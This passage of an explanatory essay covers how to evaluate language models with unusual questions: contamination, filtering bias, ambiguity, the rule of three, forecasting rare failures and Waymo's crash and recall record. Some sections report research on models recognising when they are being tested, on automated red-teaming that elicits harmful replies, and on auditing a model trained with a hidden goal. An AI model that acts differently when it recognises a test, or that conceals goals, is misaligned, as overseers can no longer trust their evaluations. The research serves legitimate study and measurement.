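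Testers can defend against contamination by never publishing the test set, or by generating a new one after the model's training has ended. Outsiders can't check a private set for mistakes, and a company that hosts a model receives the questions when someone tests it. Fresh questions keep a model from recalling exact answers, but the MuSR result suggests that practice on one set of questions can raise scores on new ones of the same type. A fresh set should therefore include problems that require the same ability in a different form.

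### Test sets made of failures

People who post odd questions online tend to choose the ones that models got wrong. If a model fails 10 of 1,000 questions and a tester publishes only those 10, readers see only failures, although the model's failure rate was 1 percent. Some benchmarks also drop questions that many models can answer. This makes the test harder, but its scores no longer estimate performance on the original questions. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) warns that such filtering can remove every question that tests a skill the task needs, because the model used for filtering already has that skill.

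Filtering can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a benchmark uses four models to filter its questions and keeps only those that at most one of them answers correctly. On 100 of the candidate questions, exactly one of the other three models is right, so model A's answer decides whether the question stays. If A gets 60 of them right, the benchmark drops those 60, and A has failed all of the 40 that remain. Justin Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, proves that a model used for filtering never scores higher on the resulting set than it would have if an outside model had taken its place in the filter, provided the benchmark scores the same answers that were used for filtering.

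Looking only at a model's failures also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and a model fails all of those along with 3 percent of the other 980. The faulty questions account for 41 percent of its 49 failures. If a better model fails only 1 percent of the sound questions, that share rises to 67 percent. The same effect helps explain why OpenAI found so many flaws among tasks that o3 often failed. The roughly 82 flawed tasks made up 59.4 percent of those it reviewed but only 16 percent of the full 500.

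A tester can prevent much of this by fixing the set of questions before running any model and reporting every result. If a benchmark's designers have to filter questions for difficulty, they should leave the models they used for filtering out of the ranking.

### Prompts that look like tests

A model may recognize a strange question as a test. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that Claude 3 Opus came across an out-of-place statement during a test and suggested that someone had "inserted [it] as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". It also describes a 2025 study in which nine leading models judged whether each of 1,000 transcripts came from a test or from real use. Each model's score was the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The best score was 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

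Research from 2026 supports the general finding. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that all six models it examined computed different internal values for test prompts than for ordinary ones. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* lists a rigid format, such as multiple choice, and resemblance to a known benchmark among the signs of a test.

A model that can recognise a test does not necessarily behave differently in one. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, which covers 37 open models, treats the two separately. Most of this research also concerns safety tests rather than everyday puzzles. Recognising an odd question as a test could help or hurt a model's answer. The model might look harder for an unstated constraint, or it might find a trick where there is none, as many did with the altered riddles. To check for this, a tester can ask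 the car wash question on its own and again within a longer request to plan a Saturday's errands, then compare the answers.

### Questions that people read differently

Some of the people who chose walking in Opper's poll may have understood the car wash question differently from its author. A writer for MotorBiscuit also suspected that the wording affected the answer. In *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot*, ChatGPT first recommended walking, then recommended driving when the writer asked about wanting to "get my car washed". With only one answer to each wording, the difference could be due to chance. The new wording also makes the purpose of the trip clearer, and a question that states too much of the constraint no longer tests whether a model can infer it.

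Ambiguity also affects established tests of common sense. *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning* (2024) collected plausibility ratings for each answer and found questions whose official answer was not the highest rated. Both people and models did poorly on these questions. For *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, an outside checker disagreed with the official marking on 7 of 100 sampled questions. The developers then reworded 43 questions, or 5.3 percent of the test, to make them clearer.

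The remedy is to ask people first, but five judges can easily miss a real disagreement. Suppose a question passes if at least 80 percent of judges choose the same answer. If 70 percent of people prefer one answer, at least four out of five judges will choose it 53 percent of the time. With 20 judges, the question would pass only 24 percent of the time.

### A protocol for a sound probe

Psychologists who study babies and animals also can't assume that their subjects understand a task as an adult human would. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recommends their experimental methods to AI researchers.

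Even a well-designed question needs to be asked more than once. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a test of elementary tasks, the top five models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single attempt. When they had to be right on all four attempts across closely related variants, they averaged 85.8 percent. Much of that drop is expected, since a model that is right 97 percent of the time would get all four independent attempts right 89 percent of the time.

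Results on one kind of unfamiliar question also may not carry over to another. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on several out-of-distribution test sets after accounting for their accuracy on familiar data. Depending on the model, a better score on one set could go with a better or a worse score on another.

A tester who wants to draw a conclusion from odd questions can therefore proceed as follows:

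1. Before running any model, fix the questions and the marking rules, and write down what a pass and a failure would each show.
2. Write the questions as minimal pairs, and add control questions that test the necessary facts and steps separately.
3. Confirm that each question has a solution, and have about 20 people answer it. Reword or drop questions on which they disagree.
4. Search public text for the question and for paraphrases of it. If the conclusion depends on the question being new, use a model whose training data are open to inspection.
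5. Split the questions at random and publish only half. If later models improve more on the published half, contamination is a likely cause.
6. Ask every question several times, both alone and within an ordinary request. Record the full prompt, the output limit, any tools and whether reasoning mode was on.
7. Include several unrelated kinds of question, and report the results for all of them, including those that every model got right.

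## From odd questions to failure rates in use

A sound set of probes measures how a model handles certain kinds of question. How often the model will fail its users also depends on how often they ask such questions. If each kind of request k makes up a share w of all requests, and the model fails on a fraction r of them, the overall failure rate is

w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + w₃r₃ + …

Probes help estimate the fractions r, but the shares w have to come from records of use. In CORE-100, GPT-5.4 was wrong in 53 percent of the scenarios in which an object had to be at the destination. If those scenarios are typical of such errands, and one request in 10,000 is about such an errand, GPT-5.4 would make about 53 of these mistakes in a million requests. If only one request in a million is, the same error rate would produce about one mistake in two million requests.

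### The rule of three

A tester can estimate the overall rate directly by drawing requests at random from real use and checking the replies. If the system fails on each request with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. A system with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in more than 95 percent of such tests. This is the *rule of three*: no failures in n independent trials put the rate below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. After 300 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as 1 percent.

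Much lower rates matter in a large service. At a million requests a day, a failure rate of one in 10,000 produces about 100 failures a day, yet a test of 300 requests would find none 97 percent of the time. Ruling out a rate that high takes 30,000 trials without a failure. If one failure turns up, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 47,000 trials.

The rule holds only if the trials come from the same distribution as users' requests. Someone who writes 300 odd questions and gets 300 right answers cannot conclude that fewer than 1 percent of users' requests will fail, because those requests had no chance of entering the sample. A 50 percent failure rate on odd questions also doesn't imply a similar rate on ordinary ones, especially if the tester kept questions because models had failed them. Repeated runs of a single question give an upper limit on the failure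 rate for that question only.

Random samples of requests usually miss the rare kinds. Probes can cover a rare kind thoroughly, but only if someone has thought of it.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Evaluators can study rarer failures by measuring more than whether each query passed or failed once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's reply will show a particular bad behaviour. A query with a probability of one in 1,000 will almost always look safe in a single trial, but it is riskier than one with a probability of one in a million.

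The team converted each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), and looked at the ten highest scores in the sample. Let ψ(n) be the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large n this score often follows a straight line in ln n:

ψ(n) = c + k · ln n.

Jones and colleagues fitted c and k to the ten highest scores and extended the line to larger numbers of queries. On this line, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor.

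Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries the tenth highest probability is 0.01 percent and the highest is 0.1 percent. Then −log₁₀ p falls from 4 to 3, so it is multiplied by three quarters, and the forecast applies that factor repeatedly. For simplicity, the table uses a line through these two points rather than all ten.

| One query in | −log₁₀ p | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
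| 100 | 4 | 0.01% | Sample |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% | Sample |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% | Forecast |

To test the method, the team had a language model write queries asking how to make 19 dangerous substances. They measured how likely four Claude models were to give a specific harmful reply. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of sample sizes, 72 percent were that close. The average error over that range was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores.

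Another test was closer to ordinary use. The team wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked multiple-choice questions on topics like seeking power. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no instructions in the sample had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most.

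Low probabilities can also add up. If 10,000 queries each have a one in 10,000 chance of producing a bad reply, the chance of at least one bad reply is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues found that the total risk could be high even when no single query was very risky.

The method still assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. A kind of question missing from the sample cannot affect the line, and with only ten points, chance can tilt it. The team tested forecasts across at most three orders of magnitude, but a popular service may receive billions of queries. In the example above, the line reaches 50 percent probability at about one query in 100 billion, eight orders of magnitude beyond the sample. The tester must also define the failure in advance and detect it automatically, which is easier for a known harmful sentence than for bad advice about an errand.

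### Searching for odd inputs automatically

A tester can train another model to find risky queries instead of waiting for them to turn up. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, did this in 2025. According to its summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used reinforcement learning to train agents to write realistic prompts that would make open-weight models, including Llama and Qwen, behave in ways the researchers had described in ordinary language.

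Rare behaviours make this difficult because the agent seldom gets a reward. Suppose one prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 replies and another once in a million. A hundred replies to each will almost certainly contain no example, so the agent cannot learn that the first prompt is better. Transluce described a solution in a talk, *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*. It samples from a separate *proposal model* and uses the samples to calculate a lower bound on the behaviour's probability, which gives the agent a smoother reward.

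The standard mathematics behind such bounds is short. Let p(y) be the probability that the target model gives reply y to a prompt, q(y) the probability that the proposal model gives it, and r(y) a score from 0 to 1 for how well the reply fits the description. Because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms,

ln E[r(y)] ≥ E′[ln p(y) − ln q(y) + ln r(y)],

where E averages over the target model's replies and E′ over the proposal model's. Suppose the proposal model chooses evenly among ten replies that fit the description perfectly, and the target model gives each of them a probability of one in a million. The right-hand side is then ln(0.000001/0.1), so the target model shows the behaviour at least once in 100,000 replies. The tester learns this without waiting for the target model to produce an example.

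A lower bound can show that a behaviour occurs, but not that it is absent. It also applies to the prompts the agent found, which may be unlike anything users write. Jones and colleagues warn that searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss others by covering the wrong kind of input or settling on a mediocre prompt. To get a failure rate from a discovery, a developer would have to check how often similar prompts occur in the service's records.

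A related experiment suggests how much an automated search can miss. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent investigated a model that researchers had trained to have a hidden goal. It succeeded 13 percent of the time under realistic conditions, partly because it fixated on early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. If a search with that higher success rate never raises false alarms and finds nothing, a 50 percent suspicion that a model has such a flaw should fall only to about 37 percent.

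### Crash rates for driverless cars

Driverless cars offer a rare chance to compare odd failures with a measured failure rate, because US companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over the full distance, that is about 180 crashes instead of 1,020, or 82 percent fewer.

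The human figure includes an upward correction for crashes that nobody reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about three quarters. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, an outside study by IIHS, which US insurers fund, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving and found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that driverless cars often travel empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag opened also fell, by 82 percent, and airbags open whether or not the car has passengers.

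Waymo's cars had no crashes with serious injuries in three cities, so the rule of three applies, with each mile counted as a trial. The table gives rates per million miles.

| City | Miles driven | Highest rate consistent with no crashes | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

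The record in Los Angeles is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate. The margin in Austin is so small that a slightly stricter test would remove it. In Atlanta, human drivers covering the same distance would have had about two such crashes on average and none about 15 percent of the time, so Waymo's clean record there is weak evidence of a lower rate. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to compare fatal crashes.

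Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, and its cars did not drive on them without a human during the IIHS study. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, freeways account for 22 percent of human drivers' police-reported crashes. In 2025, Waymo expanded onto freeways, which neither comparison had measured.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo described the first reported cases of its cars entering closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, its cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo said the cars had either failed to recognise the zone or wrongly given priority to avoiding other hazards. It had installed a software fix on every affected car by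 29 June.

On 5 November, three Waymo driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101. The next day, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the construction incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over their handling of closed freeway lanes and their failures to stay stopped for police hand signals.

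These were only partly failures on unfamiliar input. A construction zone is rare in any given mile, and its layout of signs and cones may be new, so failing to recognise one fits the long-tail explanation. But a large fleet meets such zones regularly, and by November Waymo had known about the problem for months. Giving priority to another hazard is a different kind of error. It loosely resembles the car wash mistake, in which a prominent cue outweighs a constraint. Police cars holding back traffic are probably less familiar than a closed lane.

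Entries into a closure without a collision do not affect the crash rate, so Waymo's low rate is compatible with the regulator's concern. Entries per closure encountered would be a more relevant measure, but Waymo's safety data cover crashes and miles. The seven entries in one day also suggest that miles driven by one fleet are not fully independent trials. The cars share software, so one unusual situation can make many of them fail at once, and the rule of three then makes a record without failures look more reassuring than it is.

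Other recalls differ in how unusual the input was. In May 2026, Waymo reported that its cars might slow but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). Floods are uncommon, but the cars had detected the water and still responded wrongly. An earlier recall concerned cars that stopped for a school bus, then moved off while its red lights were still flashing (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Stopped school buses are common on American roads, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for that error.

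### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) describes videos of Waymo cars stopped at the dark lights, some in the middle of an intersection.

The cars' rule was to treat an intersection with a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask remote staff to confirm its choice. The power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and some cars waited so long for a reply that they added to the congestion. A small excess of requests is enough to cause such delays. If staff can answer 100 requests a minute and 120 arrive, 1,200 are waiting after an hour, and a new request waits 12 minutes.

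By this account, each dark light was a familiar input, but having so many at once was unfamiliar. Testing one car at one dark light would not have revealed the problem. Waymo also states that its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. That figure counts only successes, so we can't use it to calculate a failure rate or apply the rule of three.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce requests for help, but cars still need a working connection to make them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage had also knocked out mobile phone networks, and warned that hundreds of stopped robotaxis could block roads after an earthquake, flood or fire.
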